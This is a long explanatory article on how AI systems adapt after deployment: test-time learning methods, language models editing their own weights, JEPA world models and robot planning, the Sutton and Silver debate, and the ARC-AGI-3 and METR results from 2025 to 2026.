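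GRPO rewards an answer that is correct now, regardless of what the previous version would have answered. It improved only modestly on changed facts, by 1.6 points on average and 6.2 at best. It did badly on the company filings, where the model had to predict whether a share price would rise over the next 30 days. Such predictions are often right by luck, and GRPO reinforces lucky guesses as much as good ones. SDFT reached about 62% on later years in this test, but that figure is shaky because few later years were left to predict by the end of the sequence.

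GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain when its prompt adapted to biology. A harness could save the finance prompt separately and load it again for finance questions, so this is weaker evidence against notes than it seems. GEPA also learned changed facts better than any other method, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, which a harness couldn't fix as easily.

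In the email tasks, each step depended on the last, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. ACE's file of advice raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. SFT raised Qwen3-8B from zero to 40%, but it trained the model on a stronger model's recorded work rather than on its own experience. The fine-tuned model completed 6.7% of ten-step chains.

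Notes and weight updates can also work together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) tested agents that kept earlier experience in their context, with and without weight updates. Updating the weights with GRPO raised the average score for every way of managing the context, and for one of them it helped in all 20 runs. On a set of real programming problems, GRPO and another weight-update algorithm, SDPO, both left fewer attempts unfinished, but only GRPO solved more problems, while SDPO led to more wrong submissions. These results count against the view that notes make weight updates unnecessary, at least for the agents tested.

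### Editing weights by hand

In November 2026, several groups reported a stranger approach, in which an LLM edits weights without gradient descent, roughly as a programmer edits code. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT called it weight-space programming. They gave GPT-6 Astra a Python environment where it could read and change the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and run that model up to 50 times.

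The small model had an obvious fault. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, 85 of its first 96 answers to mathematics problems reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, because it tended to repeat itself. Astra traced the repetition to a direction in the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, and weakened what two layers wrote along that direction. A common edit of this kind is

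W ← W − α u uᵀ W

where *u* is a direction of length 1 and α is the fraction to remove. If a layer writes (3, 4), the direction is (1, 0) and α is 0.05, the layer will write (2.85, 4) after the edit.

Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on a test of following instructions rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. The share of mathematics answers that the model finished before running out of tokens also rose, from 7% to 66.9%. This could explain the whole gain in mathematics without any improvement in mathematical ability.

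A control experiment supports this explanation. Gemma 3 270M is also weak at mathematics but rarely repeats itself, and Astra's best edit raised the model's MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The MIT group concluded that editing can remove an obstacle to an ability a model already has but may not be able to create a new ability.

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra make 16 attempts to raise models' scores on seven kinds of test by editing their weights. One edit of 1,023 weights raised the small model's MATH-500 score by 29 points, but two repeat attempts gained 27 and 5. On a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the best candidate lowered the MATH-500 score from 97.70% to 97.35%, although it had appeared to gain almost 30 points on the practice problems. The larger model's biggest gain on any new test problems was 3 points. In six of the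 16 attempts, Astra kept the original weights.

A model can also edit itself. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a model raised its own score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 11.8% to 61.0%. Changing just 32 numbers in one layer was enough to reach 59.9%. These numbers control how quickly parts of the layer forget earlier text.

### The 27-billion-parameter model that edited itself

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a copy of its weights, its graded answers to practice problems, and 20 opportunities to run itself. Software prevented the model from using gradients or training algorithms. When it proposed an edit, the edited and original versions answered the same problems with the same random seeds, which reduced the effect of luck on the comparison.

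The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer that uses a compressed running memory of the text. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems that the model hadn't seen, each answered eight times. As in the MIT experiment, fewer answers ran out of tokens. In one example, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times. The edit fixed a fault, and nothing suggests that it taught the model any mathematics.

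Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over eight sessions. In five sessions, the model withdrew its edit. The other three produced edits that raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the 0.5-point gain wasn't statistically significant, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). But every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last. If the sessions had run in the opposite order, accuracy would have started at 63.8% and fallen. The results therefore don't show improvements building on one another, which both continual learning and recursive self-improvement require.

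*Self-WSP* offers some evidence that edits can accumulate. Further runs starting from an edited model raised its MATH-500 score from 24.7% to 32.2%, but its GSM8K score by only about one more point.

In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues replaced eight rows of one matrix with strong random noise, which reduced the model's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model found the matrix and capped its extreme values, and accuracy recovered to 33.0%. It also capped values in 19 healthy matrices, and accuracy would have recovered to 55.0% if it had changed only the damaged one. The fault was easy to spot because the damaged matrix contained a weight 1,397 times the size of a typical one, but the repair also worked on image problems that were not used to find it.

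The three smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability emerges with scale. They may be right, but they tested only one family, and by 26 November The Rio Times had found no independent replication.

An editor can also find a useful change without understanding it. This may have happened in *Self-WSP*, where the model's explanation of a successful edit didn't match what the edit did. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that successful edits may come from search, since Astra could try dozens of versions and keep the best. In its tests, a model that couldn't run code or try out the network relied mostly on simple arithmetic and prior expectations. *WeightBench* (2026) found that LLMs could write small working control networks from scratch but couldn't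 repair or compress large models precisely enough to avoid serious damage elsewhere. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra probably learned its methods from people's earlier experiments.

### From small models to the frontier

Most of these results come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and may not carry over to models with hundreds of billions. There is some reason for optimism about ordinary training, because larger networks forget less. Direct editing looks less promising at that scale so far, because its strongest gains came from small models with a glaring fault that a company would normally fix before releasing a leading model.

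Companies do update the weights of widely used products, but in a simpler way. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said in September 2025 that it uses data on which suggestions users accept to retrain its autocomplete model, and that it releases new versions several times a day. This resembles Millidge's proposal to pool experience in one central model, applied to a narrow task with fast and plentiful feedback. All customers get the same model, rather than one adapted to their own work.

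### A separate copy for every user

A model that learned each customer's preferences in its weights would need a different set of weights for each customer. For the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, a million full copies of 140 GB each would take up 140,000 TB. Reading the weights would be a bigger problem than storing them. The hardware has to read all the weights to produce a token, and providers keep costs down by reading them once for many users at the same time. Producing one token for each of 50 users requires reading 140 GB of weights if they share a model, but 7,000 GB if each has a separate copy, plus the users' caches in both cases.

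Most of this objection doesn't apply to LoRA. A rank-16 adapter covering every large matrix in that model has about 207 million numbers and takes up 0.41 GB, so a million adapters would take up about 410 TB. Generating one token for each of 50 users, each with their own adapter, would require reading roughly 161 GB, only 15% more than with no adapters. S-LoRA, a system that Ying Sheng and colleagues described in 2023, can serve thousands of adapters from a single shared model. The objection remains strong for methods that change all the weights, as four of the eight in the comparison did, and for networks that grow each time they sleep.

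Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so one pass over a working day of 100,000 tokens takes about as much as reading three more days' worth. Reinforcement learning takes more. Practicing 20 tasks, with eight attempts of 10,000 tokens at each, means generating 1.6 million tokens, or 16 times the day's work, before any training begins.

Adapters also go out of date. An adapter adjusts one particular set of weights, so a company that releases a new model has to train every customer's adapter again from saved records. Written notes carry over, although the new model may interpret them differently.

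Someone also has to check each update. A company can test one new model for weeks before release, but it can't do that for a million private versions that change every night. According to The Rio Times, Fan and colleagues ask for a person to approve every self-made model. At that scale, this would mean a million approvals a day, so software would have to do most of the checking.

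## 2025 to 2026: companies that bet on world models and learning from experience

All the methods described so far start with an LLM and add something to it. Several well-known researchers think this is the wrong starting point, and investors have given them billions of dollars to try others. LeCun wants a system that learns from video to predict the effects of its actions. Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work at DeepMind, want systems that learn by acting and observing the results. Both ideas are older than the companies now pursuing them, and each has some experimental support.

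### Predicting features instead of pixels

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. One way to train one is to have a network predict the next frame of a video, much as LLMs predict the next token of a text. In slides from an April 2026 lecture, which French Tech Journal (2026) posted, LeCun wrote that such prediction works very well for text but not for "high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data" such as video.

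An LLM can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but there are too many possible images to do the same for video frames. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10^473,000 different images. If a network instead predicts a single frame, and training penalizes the error at each pixel, its best prediction is the average of the possible futures. When a ball is equally likely to roll left or right around a post, that average shows a faint ball on each side, even though the real ball will be on only one.

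Newer video generators avoid this blur by picking one possible future at random and drawing it sharply. Much of their computation still goes to details that don't matter, such as the position of every leaf on a tree outside the window when the task is to pick up a cup.

In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It has two main networks. An encoder turns the input into embeddings (lists of numbers, as in retrieval), and a predictor uses the embedding of what is visible to predict the embedding of what is hidden or comes next. Training compares embeddings rather than pixels, so the encoder can lower the error by leaving out the leaves, whose motion is unpredictable, while keeping the position of the cup.

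Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, scaled this up at Meta while LeCun still worked there. They cut videos into small patches, hid some of them, and trained the networks to minimize

error = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here *x* is the visible part of the video, *y* is the whole video, and Δ marks the positions of the hidden patches. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over the hidden patches only. The largest encoder had about a billion weights and trained on more than a million hours of video.

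V-JEPA 2's embedding is abstract because training doesn't reward it for preserving unpredictable detail. The embedding is still larger than the picture, with 360,448 numbers for a 256-by-256 frame. Both networks are transformers, so LeCun disagrees with LLM developers more about the data and the training objective than about the type of network.

### How to prevent collapse

A JEPA model can minimize its training error without learning anything useful. If the encoder gives every video the same embedding, say all zeros, the predictor can always output zeros and be exactly right, but the embedding contains no information. Researchers call this collapse. LLMs don't have this problem, because the next token in the training text is fixed and the network can't change it to make the task easier.

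V-JEPA 2 uses the slowly changing copy of the encoder to avoid collapse. The copy's weights are a running average of the encoder's recent weights, and the training algorithm never adjusts them directly to reduce the error. Training therefore can't lower the error by moving the prediction and the target toward each other. Producing the same output for every input would still give zero error, but in practice training doesn't reach that solution.

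Another remedy is to penalize embeddings that aren't spread out. A method called SIGReg projects the embeddings onto many random directions and checks whether the values along each direction form a bell curve. A collapsed encoder fails this check because all its values are the same. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) justifies the method mathematically. A distribution's projections onto all possible directions fully determine it, though software can check only a sample of them. With this penalty, *LeWorldModel* (2026) trained a model of just 15 million weights directly from pixels. The model planned up to 48 times faster than world models that rely on large pretrained networks, with competitive results on simple control tasks.

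*AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that existing remedies prevent embeddings from collapsing completely but can still lose information about cause and effect. For example, an embedding might vary a lot with the lighting and background but leave out the small block that a robot has to push.

### From prediction to action

After this training, V-JEPA 2 can fill in missing parts of a video, but it has no information about what a robot's actions do. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of people operating a robot arm by remote control. Given the current embedding, the position of the arm and a movement, it predicts the embedding a quarter of a second later. The recordings included failed attempts, and none of the attempts were labeled as successes or failures.

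To assign the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place. The software then looks for the action *a* that minimizes

distance(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where *s* is the position of the arm, *z* is the embedding of the current camera image, and z_goal is the embedding of the goal picture. It tries 800 random movements, keeps those with the best predicted results, samples new movements close to them, and does this ten times. The arm makes the winning movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts over.

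V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose one movement, while Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that the researchers also tried, took four minutes. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, calls this a roughly 15-fold advantage, but V-JEPA 2-AC also considered ten times as many movements, so it was about 150 times faster per movement considered. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that drawing every pixel is a wasteful way to plan.

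### The robot experiments

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They ran each task ten times in each laboratory and compared the system with Octo, a model that learns to copy recorded robot actions. They also compared it with Cosmos in the second laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo | Cosmos (second laboratory only) |
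|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | not tested |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | not tested |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did better than Octo on every task except the easiest, although Octo was trained on over a million robot recordings and V-JEPA 2-AC on 23,000. The samples are small, however. Sixteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 58% to 92%. The robot also picked up and placed the box more often than it grasped it in the simpler task, because for picking and placing, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination.

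People therefore did part of the planning. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Assran and colleagues write that longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. LeCun himself objects to LLMs because their errors accumulate. The robot uses a new camera image after each movement to correct its course, much as a programming agent uses error messages.

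For long tasks, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of world models. His example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level plans in terms of the distance to Paris and sets the goal of getting to the airport. The level below works out how to reach the street and find a taxi, and still lower levels would control individual movements. In the robot experiments, people did the upper level's job by providing the intermediate pictures. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) still called the performance of such planning promising but limited.

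The experiments don't show that a JEPA learns as efficiently as a child, either. The model trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times what the four-year-old in LeCun's example has seen, and the robot could grasp a box only a quarter of the time. The child also has a body to practise with, which makes the comparison a little unfair but also suggests that watching isn't enough.

### A world model that adapts while it plans

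V-JEPA 2's weights stay fixed while the robot works, as an LLM's do. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, June 2026), which LeCun co-authored, describes a world model that changes its weights during a task. NYU CDS highlighted the model in *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* in November 2026.

Suppose a model trained to push blocks of four shapes now has to push a square one. It predicts that a push will move the block three centimetres, but the next image shows that the block moved two. The software takes one step of gradient descent to reduce this error, usually changing only the last layers of the encoder and predictor, and then plans the next push with the updated model. It needs no reward or human label because the next image provides the correct answer. This avoids much of the difficulty of turning a day's work into training data for an LLM.

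Adapting nearly doubled the success rate on unfamiliar block shapes. In unfamiliar mazes, it raised success from 53% to 66% with one of the two planning methods, or to 79% when the software updated the predictor's first layer instead of its last. It also raised the success rate of a model trained on 1,000 recordings of one shape from 28% to 61% on that shape, while a fixed model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached 44%. The extra computation took at most 0.03 seconds per planning step.

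The gains were small when the researchers changed the block's colour to red, probably because the model relied on colour to tell the movable block from a fixed marker. All the tests used simple simulated worlds. Every attempt began with the original weights, so the model kept nothing it had learned from one maze to the next. The method helps a JEPA adapt in the short term, but Wang and colleagues leave continual learning to future work.

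### The "Era of Experience"

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI had learned about as much as it could from human data in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. They wrote that imitating people can make a system competent at many things, but probably not superhuman at the most important ones, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the data yet. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits. To do better, it would have needed to make predictions, run experiments and revise its beliefs.

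They describe a health assistant that would follow a user for months through a watch and other sensors instead of answering isolated questions. If the user asked to get fitter, a network would combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the user's satisfaction would gradually correct how the network weighed them. The assistant would also have a world model, which might predict how the user's sleep would change after a recommendation to join a gym. It would keep correcting this model as results came in.

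The most important part of the proposal is the source of the reward. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is guessing how the cake will turn out, whereas someone who eats the cake can report the result. Silver and Sutton think that a system trained on experts' ratings can't discover strategies that the experts underrate. A reward based on results avoids that limit, but it arrives slowly and may be hard to interpret. If the user sleeps better in May, the cause could be the gym or the end of a stressful project. Silver and Sutton note that nobody can complete a drug trial overnight, and they expect such delays to slow AI's self-improvement.

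A system that learns from experience can still learn slowly. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation, according to a writer at Transformer who passed her own driving test after about 50 hours of practice. At 25 miles an hour, 200 million miles would take 8 million hours. The gap is enormous, although this comparison overstates it because Waymo's cars kept collecting miles long after they could drive.

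In that essay, Silver and Sutton wrote that the shift to learning from experience may already have begun with LLMs, citing the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's reasoning models. Their other example was DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

### Sutton's case against LLMs

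Sutton was harsher in a September 2025 interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. He argued that LLMs are a dead end because they learn what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen if the LLMs themselves acted. He said that intelligence requires a goal, and that predicting the next token isn't one because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world. In his view, a model without a goal can't learn from its mistakes, because nothing makes one response right and another wrong.

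Patel replied that an LLM can predict a user's response if asked. Sutton answered that this isn't a prediction in the sense he cares about, because the model won't change if the user responds differently. AdaJEPA is a small-scale example of what he means, since an unexpected result changes its weights before the next action.

Patel also pointed out that reinforcement learning already gives LLMs a goal, such as solving olympiad problems, which they could by then do at gold-medal level. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is a special case because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical assumption but has to learn what an action will do in the physical world.

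Sutton's description fits pretraining much better than it fits the LLMs people now use. In the candy-hearts problem, RLVR rewarded the attempts that reached 73, regardless of what a human would have written. Programming extends this beyond pure mathematics, because a model that runs its code gets real information about how a computer behaves. But RLVR usually adjusts only the probabilities of tokens the model wrote, not its predictions of the computer's output. It also stops when the developers release the model. So Sutton is right that a deployed LLM with fixed weights doesn't learn from the consequences of its actions. But keeping the weights fixed is the developers' choice, and it doesn't show that the network couldn't learn from those consequences.

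The deeper disagreement is about whether learning from experience should start from an LLM. Patel thinks an LLM's knowledge of human text is a good basis, since a model needs to get some answers right before reinforcement learning can improve it. Sutton agrees that this could work in principle. He predicts that it will fail in practice because researchers who start from human knowledge tend to become attached to it and are then overtaken by methods that scale better, as happened in chess and Go. On this view, LLMs followed his bitter lesson by using vast amounts of computation, but their reliance on human knowledge will make them another example of it.

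They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel said that children imitate adults and that some skills, such as hunting seals in the Arctic, are too complicated to work out alone. Sutton considers imitation a small addition to trial and error, and thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He may be right about people, but LLMs can now prove theorems without learning as a squirrel does, so some advanced abilities don't require that kind of learning.

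In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel called imitation a kind of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but didn't lead civilization to a dead end. This is a good reply to the claim that LLMs are useless as a starting point, but it doesn't show that they are the best one.

### Combining networks with rules

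Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Researchers once tried using rules alone. In the 1970s, Transformer recounts, a group interviewed doctors about how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked any knowledge the doctors couldn't put into words. A neural network can learn some of that knowledge from examples, while the rules provide reliability that the network lacks.

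In AlphaProof, a successful system of this kind, a network suggests proof steps and a checker with fixed rules accepts or rejects them. An LLM that uses the same checker as a tool gets much the same benefit, so successes like this don't show that superintelligence requires rules inside the network.

### What the companies have shown

AMI Labs had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026 from investors including Bezos Expeditions and Cathay Innovation, according to The News. The company says it wants to build safe, controllable systems that understand the world, keep lasting memories, reason and plan. It plans to work with manufacturers, robotics companies and biomedical firms, and eventually to develop a "universal world model". LeCun gave no date for a first release at the time. IT之家 reported that in Seoul in October, he said LLMs do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable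 sequences, and that the next advance would come from systems that understand the physical world.

The robot and maze experiments show only that predicting embeddings is an efficient way to plan short physical tasks when a picture can specify the goal. World model advocates hope to plan abstract projects in the same way, such as a company's entry into a new market. A picture can't specify that kind of goal, and someone would still have to find an embedding in which distance measures how far the project is from succeeding.

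Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, makes a more radical bet. He wants to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of knowledge for itself. Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, describes the method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are strong evidence that this can work in board games. But a program can learn from its first game of Go because one player wins even when both move at random. A program that types random characters will practically never fix a bug or prove a theorem, and if every attempt fails, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. Even AlphaProof began with human proofs. Ineffable will need a way to progress from easy tasks to hard ones without relying on human knowledge.

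Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, they present what they call the big world hypothesis, which says that the world is far more complex than any one agent because it contains many other minds. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be a rough approximation, and they argue that it should keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in. AdaJEPA gives this some support. It improved by more than 20 percentage points even on shapes it had trained on, apparently because it could specialise in the current shape.

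For the same reason, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes like a bat. To train it in simulation, people would first have to understand the problem well enough to simulate it, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't have to wait for people to do that. The interviewer objected that some self-driving companies had trained their cars mostly in simulation and adjusted them afterward. Javed replied that engineers had to keep finding and fixing the simulator's mistakes, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and fix it itself.

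Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning while using 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few little-used units in a network. His group's published experiments with the algorithm mainly address a different problem, in which networks that train for a long time become unable to learn anything new, and they are still far from Oak Lab's trillion-parameter goal.

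Outsiders can't judge Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's $3 billion company, because it hasn't explained its method. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, had raised $230 million by its public launch in September 2024. It wants to give AI "spatial intelligence", and its product Marble turns text, images or video into three-dimensional scenes that a user can explore. World Labs and AMI Labs both say they build world models, but Marble generates detailed scenes, which is close to what LeCun thinks a planner should avoid. Such scenes could still be useful places for agents to practise.

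### The same ideas in LLM companies

LLM developers have adopted parts of these programmes. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it would build "massive generative models that simulate the world". Its Genie 3 model, from August 2025, generates environments that a person or an AI agent can move around in. The simulated offices that Patel criticised let LLM agents learn from the results of their actions, although people design the offices and choose the rewards. Cursor's autocomplete model learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, a signal close to the kind of reward Silver and Sutton wanted.

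Researchers working on world models also use LLMs. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to an LLM, and the combined model got the best results among models of its size on several tests of answering questions about videos. They also suggest using language models to let people give a robot its goals in words, because people won't always have a picture of what they want. Such a robot would rely on a JEPA to predict the effects of its movements and on an LLM to interpret its instructions, so its success would be poor evidence that LLMs contribute little.

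## 2026: what agents and new discoveries show

Some objections to LLMs predict particular failures. A model that only recombines its training data should do badly in settings unlike anything in that data. A model whose errors accumulate should fail on long tasks, and one that can only imitate people shouldn't discover anything new. By the end of 2026 there were results on all three predictions, though it is often hard to say how much credit belongs to the model rather than to its software, its computing budget or the people who chose the problem.

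### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that players have to work out by experimenting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, and sometimes also undo a move or click on a cell. The games don't explain what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. Later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go", and avoided similarities with existing games, so what a language model has learned from internet text should help it very little.

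The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical person who completed a level took *h* actions and the AI took *a*, the AI's score for that level is

(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. An AI that matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%. Only actions in the game count, so the AI can think for as long as it likes between moves.

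The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, but a typical person may not be able to. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI later estimated from the records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

At the release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.50% on the 55 semi-private games. The foundation keeps these games off the internet and uses them to test commercial models. An AI that matched people on the first level of a five-level game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. So the models were either failing the introductory levels or wasting most of their actions on them. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models.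 With a second harness, the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9%.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Astra's result is the best evidence so far against the claim that LLMs always need far more experience than people do. It worked out unfamiliar rules from a few dozen actions, and its notes described each game in a compact algebra it had invented.

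The result doesn't show that Astra can retain what it learns for long. It only had to do so until the end of a game, with help from the harness, and half the human attempts lasted less than eight minutes. Patel's complaint was about what an editor learns over months. The 99.9% run was also expensive, at $18,817 or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

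### What the harness kept

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can use when it makes its next move. With the Standard harness, it has the notes it wrote in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and uses compaction to summarise the history when it gets long.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
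|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When the harness preserved Astra's reasoning, the amount Astra reasoned before each move made little difference. When the harness didn't preserve it, more reasoning usually helped a lot, probably because Astra had to work out much of the game again every time. But in that case Astra did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little, possibly because without hidden reasoning it did its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness kept.

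OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid takes up 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most about 40 pictures. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI stands to gain from this conclusion, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support it.

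ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with only its own notes. The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, since the human testers kept their memories between moves. But scores from the two harnesses can't be compared with each other. After the launch, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

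A harness can also contain the solution to a game. Researchers at Duke University designed one around a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Much of the credit for the first result belongs to the people who built the harness. This objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, because it contains no advice about games. It adds memory, which LLMs need according to the extension view.

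Astra may have practised on similar games. The foundation believes leading models had trained on puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks, partly because Gemini 3 used those puzzles' colour code in its reasoning even though the prompt never mentioned it. The semi-private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes practising on the public ones less useful. But a company could generate thousands of other games to train on, and outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI did.

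ARC Prize doesn't call the result AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It had said at the release that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system had this ability. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. But a new employee has to cope with unstated goals and colleagues who change their minds.

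### Tasks that take people hours

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. People with relevant skills first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and their times serve as the measure of difficulty. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is

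P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, since it may finish much faster than a person.

The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is more useful to anyone deciding what to delegate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both, from METR's data:

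| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

Between the last two models, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed. For Opus 4.6, the two figures imply a β of about 0.59, so its 90% horizon would be about 18 minutes.

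These numbers also test LeCun's formula for compounding errors. If a model ran the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. The actual ratios are between 5 and 10, so the models do better on long tasks than you would expect from their failures on shorter ones. Some of those failures must be due to the kind of task rather than its length. The estimates are rough, though, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

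That interval is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to defeat the model. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to half lies beyond them, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR therefore warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The estimates had also become more sensitive to modelling errors. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

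In November METR added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The 16-hour warning applied to the older set, but the longer tasks bring a different uncertainty because METR has to rely partly on estimates of how long they would take a person. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

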